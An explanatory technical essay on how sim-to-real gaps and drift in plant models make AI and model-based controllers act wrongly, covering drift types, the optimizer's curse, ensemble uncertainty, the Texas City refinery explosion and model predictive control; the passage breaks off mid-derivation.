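# Sim-to-real gaps and model drift as a safety hazard in AI systems that run physical operations

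## Models of a plant and how they come to differ from it

AI systems now run parts of chemical works, cooling systems, robot cells, production lines and warehouses. Each system acts on a model, which is a calculation of what the equipment will do next. The model may be wrong when the system starts work (a sim-to-real gap), or it may become wrong later as equipment and conditions change (drift). In both cases the system keeps sending commands to valves, motors and suppliers, so a modelling error is a safety matter.

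ENEOS Materials uses a distillation tower in Yokkaichi, Japan, to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, engineers built a simulator from plant data and used it to train a reinforcement-learning program, which improves by trial and error against a score. For the next six months, operators reviewed the program's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. Early in 2022, engineers connected it directly to the valves. It ran the tower for 35 days with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. Over the following year, it handled a seasonal temperature swing of about 40°C and daily changes in the feed, using about 40% less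 steam than manual control. Yokogawa (2023), the automation firm that supplied the program, announced its formal adoption, and Yoshiro Sakura, who manages the production technology department at ENEOS Materials, now reports more than four years of use without model-related problems. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, which contains no figure for how closely the simulator matched the tower.

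### The parts and their names

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the *plant*, whether it is a reactor, a robot cell or a warehouse. The *controller* is the software that chooses actions on the plant, using fixed rules, optimisation or a learned *policy*. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. At Yokkaichi, the plant is the tower, and the policy turns the tower's readings into settings for two valves.

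A *simulator* predicts the plant's behaviour from equations that people wrote. A *world model* learns from data to predict the likely result of a given action. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses the term more broadly, counting both physical equations and learned patterns as possible ingredients of a world model. The narrower sense is useful because the two kinds of model fail under different conditions. A world model has support only in the conditions its data cover, whereas a simulator's equations may also hold in conditions that nobody has recorded, provided they leave out nothing important.

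A *digital twin* is a model of one particular physical thing, so a simulator of distillation towers in general is not one. The US National Academies (2024), in *The Digital Twin Landscape*, also require that data from the physical counterpart keep updating the model, and that the model inform decisions about that counterpart. The UK government's *Digital Twin (official)* (2025) adds a "validation envelope", the range of conditions within which the twin mimics its counterpart, and calls for immediate reassessment if the real object has to operate outside it. Updating helps a twin stay close to its plant, but the sensors that supply the updates can go wrong. The National Academies also note that over its life the physical object may enter states far from any that engineers considered when they first checked the model.

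### The gap on the first day

In robotics, where most of the sim-to-real literature sits, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that people often run together. The *reality gap* measures how differently the simulator and the real world behave. For the dynamics, one takes the states and actions that occur in reality, compares the simulator's distribution over next states with the real one, and averages the difference. A matching expression compares simulated with real sensor readings. The *performance gap* concerns a given policy π. If J is the total reward the policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less, the gap is

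|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|.

Here, *sim-to-real gap* means this difference in performance. It does not always track the reality gap closely. A policy that tolerates differences between the simulator and the real world can transfer well even from a crude simulator, and Aljalbout and colleagues hold that exactly replicating the real world is neither achievable nor necessary. A policy can also transfer poorly from a simulator that is accurate nearly everywhere, if the simulator is wrong in the one region where the policy operates.

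Most of the errors are mundane. Simulators tend to ignore the bending of robot links and the lag in motors, and to model sensor noise as a bell curve of fixed width, when real noise varies with temperature and with what the robot is doing. They also omit the filters and limits in the manufacturer's firmware, which usually sits between the policy and the motor and which outsiders mostly cannot inspect. Process engineers use the term *model–plant mismatch* when the faulty model is inside a controller.

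Aljalbout and colleagues also list wear and heat among the effects that simulators leave out. Wear is close to zero on a new machine, so a simulator that ignores it can pass every test at commissioning and still be wrong two years later.

### Drift in terms of probability

Let x be a model's input and y the outcome it predicts. The data at any moment follow a joint distribution, p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x). Drift is a change in this distribution over time. In practice, it matters which of the two factors has changed.

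*Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes* (Jourdan, 2024) illustrates the cases with a model that predicts product quality from temperatures, pressures and forces. Suppose the model monitors a machine that moulds plastic parts, and 2% of the parts are defective at a melt temperature of 220°C.

*Input drift* is a change in p(x) alone. For example, readings of 225°C, once rare, become common in summer. The share of bad parts at any given temperature stays the same, but the model may still do worse because it was trained on few examples at 225°C.

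*Concept drift* is a change in p(y|x), the probability of an outcome y given inputs x. For example, as a machine's screw wears, the failure rate for parts made at 220°C might rise to 6%. The input readings may look the same as before, in which case checking them alone won't reveal the drift.

The *outcome frequencies*, p(y), can also change. Jourdan gives the example of a training set that engineers have enriched with defective parts because real ones are scarce. Suppose half the training parts were defective, and the model raises an alarm on 90% of bad parts and 10% of good ones. In training, nine alarms in ten are correct. On a line where one part in a hundred is bad, 10,000 parts produce 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is correct. The model and the appearance of bad parts are the same as before, but by Bayes' rule p(y|x) has changed along with p(y), so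 these categories overlap.

Terms for drift vary. Jourdan, following most of the literature, uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call a change in p(y|x) "real drift", a change in p(x) "virtual drift", and the two together "mixed drift". Mixed drift is probably normal in a factory, since a new batch of resin changes both the pressures and what a given pressure implies.

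### How fast it comes, and from what

Khan and Sadaoui also classify drift by how it unfolds over time. *Abrupt* drift replaces the old state with the new at one moment. In *gradual* drift, the old and new states are mixed and the new becomes more common, as when a warehouse's customers switch one by one to ordering in bulk. *Incremental* drift passes through intermediate states, as when a joint loosens a little every week. *Recurring* drift returns the plant to an earlier state. Many writers use "gradual" for any slow change, but the distinction matters in practice because the old model is still right for some cases during gradual drift, while incremental drift makes it slightly wrong for all of them, often by less than the noise.

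| Physical cause | What it does | Usual course |
|---|---|---|
| Wear | Joints loosen, gripper pads lose friction | Incremental |
| Fouling, catalyst deactivation | The same heat or feed achieves less | Incremental |
| Maintenance, replaced parts | Behaviour jumps, often back towards new | Abrupt |
| Recalibration | Readings jump while the plant stays the same | Abrupt |
| New raw material | The same settings give a different product | Abrupt, or recurring with the batch |
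| Season | Air and cooling-water temperatures move | Recurring |
| Supplier or customer behaviour | Lead times and order volumes change | Any of the four |

Repairs, like decay, can make a plant differ from its model. A model that has slowly adapted to a fouled heat exchanger is wrong once someone cleans the exchanger.

Jourdan reports interviews with 15 specialists in industrial machine learning, 13 of whom said that changing conditions significantly affect models after deployment. The causes they named repeatedly were sensor drift and poor data, seasonal patterns that developers had missed, changes to the machine or product, network and hardware faults, and changes in materials. Most of those who had seen a deployed model degrade said that the repair usually came after production had suffered.

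Some changes in plant data come from normal operation. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) separates changes of set point, throughput and product grade from upsets such as failed sensors, deactivated catalyst and fouled heat-transfer surfaces. Both kinds shift the data distribution, and a model built on data without a grade change will fit a new grade badly even when nothing is wrong with the plant.

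### Has the plant changed, or the sensor?

*Sensor drift* is a slow change in what a sensor reports for the same physical quantity. If the moulding machine's thermometer begins to read 3°C low, the model receives a temperature of 217°C for parts made at 220°C. The relation between *reading* and quality has changed although the machine has not, so Jourdan classes a drifting sensor as concept drift. This is statistically correct but a poor guide to maintenance, because a worn screw requires a new screw or a new model, whereas a bad thermometer requires recalibration.

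It may be impossible to tell from the readings whether the plant has changed or the sensor has drifted. Klymenko (2026) proves this for a single stream of readings in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*. When the data link is working correctly, a reading is the true value plus the sensor's bias plus noise. A slow ramp in the true value produces the same readings as an identical ramp in the bias, so no test on that stream alone can tell the two apart better than chance.

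Outside information can help distinguish a faulty instrument from a real change in the process. One example is a physical speed limit. In one of Klymenko's simulated plants, a tank, the pump can move the level by at most 0.075 cm per second, so a jump of several centimetres within a second cannot be a real change in the water level. This test misses slow drift, since the simulated sensor drifts in the tank ran at 0.01 to 0.04 cm per second. Another example is a second instrument that measures the rate of change, such as a flow meter on a tank. Summing its readings shows where the level should be, and a growing disagreement points to the level sensor. Across both simulated plants, Klymenko's method detected 207 sensor drifts from a single channel, but attributed only 2 to the instrument and 176 to the process. With a rate channel, it correctly attributed 198 of 213 to the instrument. The rate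 channel in these tests was immune to the instrument faults, which is an optimistic assumption for a real site, but the difference is large enough to leave little doubt that a second measurement is valuable.

The same ambiguity affects the *residual*, the measured value minus the value a model predicted. In *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024), the residuals for the winding temperature of ship motors drifted from around zero to around −7. The detection method treats a large rise within a few hours as a fault, and a smaller change in either direction that lasts more than a day as drift. This rule is sensible for deciding when to raise an alarm, but it cannot show whether the motor or the thermometer changed.

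For a controller, the confusion has physical results. If a level sensor slowly begins to read low, a controller that relies on it will keep adding liquid to a tank that is already full enough.

### Why acting differs from predicting

Unlike a poor weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather, a controller's error changes the plant. *Physical AI* stresses that this change carries into later states and often cannot be undone. The paper therefore argues that the controller needs to predict what will happen *if it acts*, which correlations in past records may not show. For example, if operators always opened a steam valve when a tower ran cold, the records would link open valves with low temperatures, and a model fitted carelessly to them could treat closing the valve as a way to warm the tower.

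The controller also affects its own future data, because it records only the results of actions it took. If its model wrongly rates a valve setting as harmful, the controller avoids that setting and never collects the readings that would correct the mistake. Its errors can also take the plant into states that were rare or absent in training, which is input drift caused by the policy itself.

Retraining on recent data, the obvious remedy for drift, can do harm. The Shanghai team gives the example of a robot whose gripper pads wear or whose camera mount works loose. A loose mount needs repair and recalibration, but a policy that learns from every deviation may learn to compensate for the deterioration instead. Performance then holds up for a while, and the record no longer contains evidence that the machine needs repair.

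### Operational technology and functional safety

*Operational technology*, or OT, is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, as distinct from office information technology. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The standard example is a shutdown system that trips on high pressure. Such a system normally follows a fixed rule and does not use the controller's model.

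At Yokkaichi, the engineers put rule-based limits on the program's actions and kept the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on dangerous states) active. Operators could switch the program off at any time. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura, the ENEOS Materials department manager, said at the conference covered by Control Global. Yokogawa (2025) describes a similar arrangement at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learning agents, also trained on a simulator, manage acid gas removal through a control system that keeps the plant's existing safety functions.

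These barriers limit the worst outcomes of a bad model but do not correct the model. A controller can waste steam or spoil product for months without triggering an interlock. A trip that reads pressure from the same drifting sensor as the controller may also fail when it is needed.

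## How a small model error becomes a confident wrong action

A controller uses its model to predict the results of many possible actions, then carries out the one with the best predicted result. Some predictions are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and the controller is more likely to choose an action whose prediction is too optimistic. The chosen action therefore tends to turn out worse than predicted, even when the model is right on average.

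### The best-looking option

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) calculates how much a decision maker who always picks the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value. If the options are equally good and the estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation s, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85s with 3 options and 1.54s with 10. The same calculation gives about 2.5s with 100. For example, if a controller compares 100 settings that would each yield 50 tonnes a day, using a model whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 tonnes, it will choose a setting with a predicted yield of about 55 tonnes and get 50.

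*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the general proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Estimate minus true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one. Since that difference averages zero for the best option, it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

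The overestimate is largest when all the options are equally good. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.54s. This figure comes from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction, which replaced the 0.22s produced by a simulation error. Shared errors also shrink the effect. If a model overestimates every setting by 3 tonnes, the ranking is still correct. Neighbouring valve positions usually share most of their error, so 100 of them are far from 100 independent draws, and the 2.5s figure is probably too high for most real controllers.

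A model's errors are normally unequal in a plant, because operators have tried some settings far more often than others. This biases the choice towards settings where the model is less accurate. Suppose that of 100 equally good settings, 90 lie inside the operating records, where the model's typical error is 1 tonne, and 10 lie outside, where it is 5 tonnes. The model will rank one of the 10 unfamiliar settings first about 97 times in 100.

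Overrating an option is harmless if the options are in fact equal, but it does harm when the system passes over a better one, or when the same optimistic prediction is also the evidence that the action stays within a safety limit.

### When the search covers whole policies

Reinforcement learning searches over policies, so it compares far more than 100 candidates. As a result, training finds behaviour that scores well because the model is wrong, which researchers call *model exploitation*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a slightly wrong model can become dangerously wrong when optimized against."

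*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π),

where J is again the expected total reward. Suppose some small adjustment to a policy improves its result in the model and worsens it in reality. The policies before and after the adjustment then form such a pair. The paper proves that, if policies can vary continuously, reversals must exist unless the model ranks every policy as reality does or rates them all the same. One might hope that they affect only bad policies that nobody would use, but the theorem also covers the set of policies within any chosen distance of the best. It does not say how large the reversals are, and many may be too small to matter. It also assumes a finite number of states and actions.

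Training can also steer a policy toward a model's rare errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe a model that is right 99% of the time but fails on one transition, which a policy learns to visit repeatedly. In their simplest test, an agent can cross a wall only through a narrow gap with a strong downward wind. A simulator that learned from random movements mispredicted the wind there.

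The proposed remedy is to find the conditions where the simulator is most wrong, collect data there and retrain. Across five simulated control tasks, this cut the error in the most sensitive regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training, but the average error increased on one task, a pendulum. The method needs data from the real system in the conditions where the model fails, and a plant operator can rarely allow those conditions if they are dangerous, such as an overheated reactor.

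A model can also predict reward well while misjudging the effects of actions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five sizes of one published world model on a simulated running robot. The largest was among the best at predicting reward and the worst at predicting how actions would change the robot's movement, and its performance collapsed. Five related models on one task don't establish a general rule, but they show that accurate reward prediction is weak evidence that a model predicts the effects of actions well. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that a video world model overrated unfamiliar actions and underrated familiar ones, though it still ranked whole policies correctly.

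### Errors that grow with the horizon

A controller that looks many steps ahead feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next, so an error in the first step changes the starting point for the second. The size of this *compounding error* depends on the physical process. Suppose a model adds 0.1°C of new error at each step. In a tank that loses heat to its surroundings, perhaps 90% of the existing error survives each step, and the total never exceeds 1°C. In a reactor where a warmer mixture reacts faster and releases more heat, the existing error might grow by 10% a step, and the total would reach 5.7°C after 20 steps.

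The *simulation lemma* limits how far such errors can distort the estimated value of a policy. Imagine running the same policy in the real system and in the model, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now, where γ, the discount, is a little below 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward. Let ε_T be the largest L1 error in the transitions, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and modelled probabilities of each next state. As Lobel and Parr (2024) state it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the two values differ by at most

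ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

With a perfect reward model, an L1 transition error of 0.01 and a discount γ of 0.99, the bound on the error in the value estimate is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5. An L1 error of 0.01 means that the model assigns half a per cent of the probability to the wrong next states. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so an error of half a per cent per step could put the estimate wrong by almost half the scale.

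The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps here. It is squared in the second term because a longer plan has more steps at which an error can occur, and each error has more later steps to affect. With a discount of 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps and the same transition error gives a bound of 0.45 out of 10. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some methods run a learned model for fewer than 10 steps at a time because the bound grows with the horizon.

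The 49.5 is a loose worst-case bound. The usual proof adds another half per cent of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap, which gives a bound of 33.1 for the same numbers. No smaller bound is possible, because a two-state system reaches this one. Suppose that in the model a machine runs forever and earns 1 per step, while the real machine has a half-per-cent chance at each step of breaking down permanently and earning nothing more. The model's value is 100 and the real value is 66.9, a difference of 33.1. Most disturbances in a plant reduce the value by less, because the plant recovers from them.

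When a model is used to choose a policy, it may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one chosen. Lobel and Parr's bound on the shortfall is therefore twice the bound for a single policy, or about 66 in this example. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses their result to calculate a "safe horizon". If the effective horizon is at most about 15 steps, the same transition error cannot make policy A better than policy B by more than 1 unit of reward in the model while B is better than A by more than 1 unit in reality.

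### A reactor at its temperature limit

Consider a reactor that must stay at or below 100°C. The controller sets the feed rate u, in tonnes per hour, and its model of the temperature is

T = 60 + 2u.

Every extra tonne earns money, so the optimiser raises the feed until the predicted temperature reaches the limit, at u = 20.

Deposits then build up on the cooling surfaces. Heat escapes less easily, and each tonne of feed now adds 2.3°C instead of 2°C. At u = 20, the true temperature is 60 + 2.3 × 20 = 106°C. The model still predicts 100°C, and without a measurement the optimiser would keep setting u to 20.

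Thermometer readings can correct this error. The residual, the measured temperature minus the predicted one, is 106 − 100 = +6. A common method adds the residual to the next prediction, giving T = 60 + 2u + 6. The optimiser then cuts the feed to 17, and the true temperature falls to 99.1°C. The next residual is 5.1, so the feed rises to 17.45, and after a few more rounds the reactor settles at about 100°C with a feed of 17.4. The model still has the wrong gain (the change in temperature per tonne), but the correction has made it accurate at the current feed.

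Now suppose someone cleans the cooling surfaces, which restores the gain to 2, but the thermometer starts to read 6°C low. At u = 20, the true temperature is 100°C and the display shows 94°C. The residual is −6, the corrected model becomes T = 60 + 2u − 6, and the optimiser raises the feed to 23. The true temperature rises to 106°C, but the display shows 100°C. This matches the corrected model exactly, so the controller leaves the feed at 23.

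The 94°C reading could also have had a harmless cause. If the gain had fallen to 1.7, the display would have shown 94°C at u = 20, and raising the feed to 23 would have produced a safe 99.1°C. The display would then have shown 99.1°C, compared with 100°C with the faulty thermometer, and ordinary noise might hide that difference. An independent thermometer would distinguish the two cases.

How close a plant runs to its limit matters as much as the size of the model error. If the most profitable feed rate had been 15, fouling would have raised the temperature from 90°C to 94.5°C, still below the limit. But profit often rises with throughput until the plant reaches a limit, so an optimiser runs it there, and even a modest underestimate of the temperature then pushes it over. If the model's temperature errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2°C, a plan for exactly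 100°C breaks the limit half the time. Planning for 96°C reduces that to about 2% of the time, but requires cutting the feed rate by a tenth.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Robustness via Integrated Multiple-Model Adaptive Control* (Rastegarpour, Feyzmahdavian and Isaksson) reports this pattern in a simulated chemical reactor. The product's density had to stay between 1,155 and 1,165 kg per cubic metre. A reinforcement-learning controller trained on the single best model ran close to the upper limits, where profits were higher. It could not reliably keep the density within bounds even in the first five days, when conditions seemed to match its model, and it broke the limit severely after a change of product grade on day five. The training reward penalized violations, but a penalty helps only if the model predicts the violation.

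### How an ensemble estimates uncertainty

A controller could be more cautious if it had a measure of when its model was unreliable. The usual method is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, on different samples of the same data. If f_m(s, a) is the next state that model m predicts after action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the average prediction of all M models, their disagreement is

d(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖².

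The models make similar predictions where training data are plentiful, but where data are scarce, their predictions can differ even though every model fits the training data.

In many ensembles, each model predicts a bell curve instead of a single value. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) explains that the width of each curve represents randomness in the system, which more data cannot remove, while disagreement between the models represents a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. The paper's method cuts off an imagined run when the disagreement at one step is too high, or when small uncertainties have added up over many steps. With this method, a one-wheeled robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real-world data and substantially outperformed a conventional model-based controller.

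This success depends on the models being flexible enough to represent the system and unbiased in the region where they disagree little. Drift can introduce bias there. A reactor that has run at u = 20 for years has thousands of records at that setting, so an ensemble would agree closely on 100°C. After fouling, all its members would be wrong by the same 6°C.

### Why the members can agree and be wrong

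Members of an ensemble usually share a design, so they may make the same mistake outside their training data. Networks built from ReLU units, a common component with output made of straight-line pieces, continue in straight lines beyond the training range. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested an ensemble of these networks on a curve that falls with the square of distance. At unfamiliar distances, the ensemble's error was 2.42 but its disagreement ratio was only 0.09, a result the paper calls "consensus without competence". A different ensemble had a ratio of about 1.8 in conditions where it was accurate.

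Disagreement among models can even fall as their error rises. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three world models to predict how a simulated pusher would move a T-shaped block, then changed the conditions partway through a run. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, compared with 5% of runs in which nothing changed. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement to 1.13 times normal, more than any physical change did.

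Khan and Šiljak explain that disagreement between the models responds to unusual inputs, so it can reveal input drift such as new lighting. A slippery floor is concept drift, and it leaves the images looking much the same. The models could have detected the change from the block's movement across recent frames, but they made little use of this information. Replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one hardly affected their errors. All the training data had the same friction, so training did little to teach the models to recognise a different value. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that adding more varied models would not solve the problem.

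The experiment covers one task and three lightly trained models, although tests on the original, fully trained model showed the same neglect of the block's movement. In familiar conditions, disagreement was fairly useful for identifying which single-step predictions would have large errors, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but the correlation fell to 0.22 for predictions 15 steps ahead. Vakalis reports a similar weakness away from the training data. For five models of a related type, the correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 on actions like those of a trained policy but effectively zero (0.027) on random actions.

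*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes another way long predictions can fail, in a popular type of world model that works from camera images. Predictions that began in unfamiliar states often drifted back towards situations that were common in training. Disagreement then fell, although the real system was in a different state. Where those common situations had high rewards, the model also overestimated the total reward. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their own models, so it may depend on the design.

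### Feedback, pessimism and robust planning

Model-based control can still work despite these errors. The most common defence is feedback, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, measures the result and plans again. This gives errors little time to compound. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a controller of this kind on a simulated swinging arm, over three training runs with ten tests each, and found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards. The paper suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning probably kept the controller from exploiting model errors, though it presents this comparison for only one task.

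Feedback works only if the measurements are right and the controller has time to act on them. In the fouled reactor, feedback brought the temperature back to 100°C, but only after a period at 106°C that might already have done damage. With the faulty thermometer, feedback caused the overheating. For many physical changes, the residual is still a better warning than disagreement, and on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor it rose to 2.08 times its normal level. However, the residual is available only after the action.

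*Pessimistic planning* lowers the estimated value of actions about which the data provide little information. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an action's value as the estimated reward plus the estimated value of what follows, minus a penalty Γ(s, a) that grows with uncertainty. A related method, MOReL, treats any highly uncertain region as a bad state from which the imagined run cannot escape. Pessimism makes a planner less likely to choose unfamiliar actions whose value is overestimated, but it may also make the planner reject unfamiliar actions that are better.

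This pessimistic approach assumes that the penalty is large wherever the model is wrong. If the penalty is based on ensemble disagreement or the amount of data, it will be close to zero at the reactor's usual setting of u = 20, which is where fouling causes the error. Such a penalty protects much better against errors at new settings than against drift at a familiar one. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior judgement of which values are likely. This removes the average overestimate if the probabilities are right, but Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply them.

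*Robust planning* chooses the action with the best worst-case result over a set of possible models of the plant. If the engineers allow for any gain between 2 and 2.3, the highest safe feed rate is 17.4. At that rate, the reactor stays within its limit throughout the expected fouling, but while its surfaces are clean it runs at 94.8°C and processes 13% less feed than it could. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that several forms of pessimism correspond to robust planning over particular sets of models.

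The method assumes that the set includes the real plant. If fouling raises the gain to 2.5, a feed of 17.4 produces 103.5°C. Dann and colleagues note that robust methods often require engineers to define this set in advance, which is difficult when the model is learned from data. Feedback can also remove the safety margin. If the thermometer reads 6°C low and the controller keeps correcting its model by the residual until the display reaches 100°C, the true temperature will again be 106°C, whatever gain the engineers assumed.

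Rastegarpour and colleagues tried a less cautious approach in their simulated reactor. They used four models, each with its own policy, and averaged the four policies' actions, giving more weight to the models whose recent predictions were closest to the measurements. This controller handled the change of product grade more reliably than one trained on a single model. Its guarantee holds only if the real process behaves like a weighted average of the four models, a condition the researchers built into their simulation. Because the weights depend on the measurements, a thermometer that reads low would shift weight towards models that predict lower temperatures, and their policies might allow too much feed.

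## Chemical plants: when the model of the process is out of date or too simple

Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an instrument with out-of-date calibration data misled the people running the plant for about three hours. The accident involved no AI, but many chemical plants now leave such operating decisions to controllers that act on a model, and a few use controllers trained in a simulator. Both types of controller depend on the same kinds of instrument, so a faulty reading could make them act wrongly too.

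### Texas City, 23 March 2005

That morning, operators restarted a 52-metre distillation tower after a maintenance shutdown. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable hydrocarbons into the tower for over three hours while letting none out. Liquid spilled over the top into a pipe, where its weight forced open the relief valves, and the liquid then erupted from a vent stack. The vapour caught fire at about 1:20 p.m. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

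The main level instrument covered only about 5 feet (1.5 metres) near the bottom of the tower. Investigators later worked out the true levels.

| Time | Level on the display | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% of range (8.65 ft) | 67 ft (20 m) |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 ft) | 98 ft (30 m) |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 ft) | 140 ft (43 m) |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 ft) | 158 ft (48 m) |

The display was wrong about the direction of change as well as the amount. The instrument was a *displacer*, a solid body hanging in the liquid. The liquid pushes the body upwards, and a transmitter converts that push into a level reading. The push depends on how much of the body is submerged and on the liquid's density, so technicians have to calibrate the transmitter for the density at operating temperature. Once the body is fully submerged, the reading can change only if the density does, however much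 liquid is added.

In the investigators' tests, the submerged displacer read 100% in a liquid with a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. The liquid at the base of the tower had reached about 300°F (149°C), and its specific gravity had fallen to about 0.55. The upward push on the displacer was therefore 0.55/0.705, or 78%, of the push at a 100% reading, which matches the 78% on the display. As the furnace heated the tower, the liquid became less dense, so the reading fell while the level rose.

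The transmitter thus relied on a very simple model of the process, with density as its parameter. The data sheet for calibrating it dated from 1975, when the tower was used for a different process with a different feed. Nobody had updated the sheet in 30 years, and technicians did not normally receive it because it was kept in an engineer's office. The liquid had changed when the refinery put the tower to a new use, and it changed again as the tower warmed up, so the readings could have been wrong even if the instrument had not drifted.

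The control-room operator believed that the level normally dropped as the tower heated, so the falling reading looked right. In control-engineering terms, the residual (the difference between the prediction and the measurement) was close to zero, although both were wrong.

### What else failed, and what matters for automated control

A separate high-level alarm should have sounded during the night shift, but worn and misaligned parts had jammed it. The operator took its silence to mean that the level was safe. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. The alarm on the vent drum had a hole in its float. Technicians tested that alarm every six months, usually by pushing the float up with a rod, so the alarm could pass even if the float would not rise in liquid.

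The control screens made matters worse by showing the flow into the unit and the flow out on separate pages, without calculating the balance. The outflow meter was also wrong, showing about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower when the true figure was probably zero. Even so, subtracting one reading from the other would have exposed the problem. With 20,000 barrels a day going in and 4,100 apparently coming out, the tower should have been gaining about 660 barrels an hour, or some 2,000 over three hours, yet the display showed its level falling. Klymenko's simulated plants used the same kind of check, comparing a level sensor with a record of flows.

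An automated controller would have received the same false level, but it would not necessarily have done worse than the operators. The startup procedure called for the tower's outlet valve to be in automatic mode with a target level of 50%, but the operator had closed it by hand after a muddled instruction about which storage tanks were full. The false reading never fell below 78% while the tower was filling, so a simple automatic controller with the 50% target would have held the valve open to let liquid out. With a target of 97%, a level the operator thought normal at that stage, the same controller would have closed the valve as the reading fell. The danger of a wrong reading therefore depends partly on the target and on what the controller does to reach it.

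It would be a mistake to blame the disaster on one transmitter, because several other factors had little to do with control. All 15 people who died were in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the vent drum. The vent stack had no flare to burn off the vapour. The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and managers had repeatedly cut budgets for staff and training. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributed the disaster to "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation".

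However, some of the organisational failures carry over. Maintenance records listed repairs to the high-level alarm as closed, but workers said they had never completed them. An earlier safety review had judged overfilling not credible because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm. A diagnostic program that used the maintenance records to decide which sensors to trust would also have relied on the alarm.

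The tower also had no automatic shutdown. The safeguards that investigators listed included a system that cuts off the feed when the liquid level is high and operates independently of the normal controls. To help at Texas City, this system would have needed its own working level measurement. New equipment alone would not have been enough. In December 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another tower during startup because a newly installed level transmitter had failed.

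### Model predictive control

The simplest common controller, known as PID, compares one measurement with its target and adjusts one valve. The size of the adjustment depends on the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. A PID controller does not explicitly predict what the plant will do.

*Model predictive control*, or MPC, adds that prediction. It often sits above a group of PID controllers and sends them their targets. Every minute or so, it goes through the same steps:

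1. It reads the instruments and estimates the current state of the plant.
2. It uses a model to predict how temperatures, levels and other quantities would respond to a planned series of moves over, say, the next hour.
3. It searches for the series with the lowest cost that keeps every prediction within its limits.
4. It carries out only the first move in that series.
5. It compares the next measurement with the prediction, uses the difference to correct later predictions, and begins again.

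For a single temperature, the cost in step 3 might be

Σ (ŷ_{k+i} − r)² + λ Σ (Δu_{k+i})²,

where ŷ_{k+i} is the temperature predicted i steps ahead, r is the target and Δu is the change in the steam valve at each step. A larger λ makes the controller move the valve more gently. Real controllers weigh many such quantities at once, and often include the price of steam or the value of the product.

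Correcting the prediction at each step lets MPC tolerate a fair amount of error in the model, but only up to a point. Suppose the model assumes that each extra tonne of steam per hour raises a column's temperature by K_model degrees, while the true figure is K. The temperature is e degrees below its target, and λ is zero. The controller adds e/K_model tonnes, which raises the temperature by eK/K_model. If the column settles before the next move, the remaining error is

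e(1 − K/K_model).

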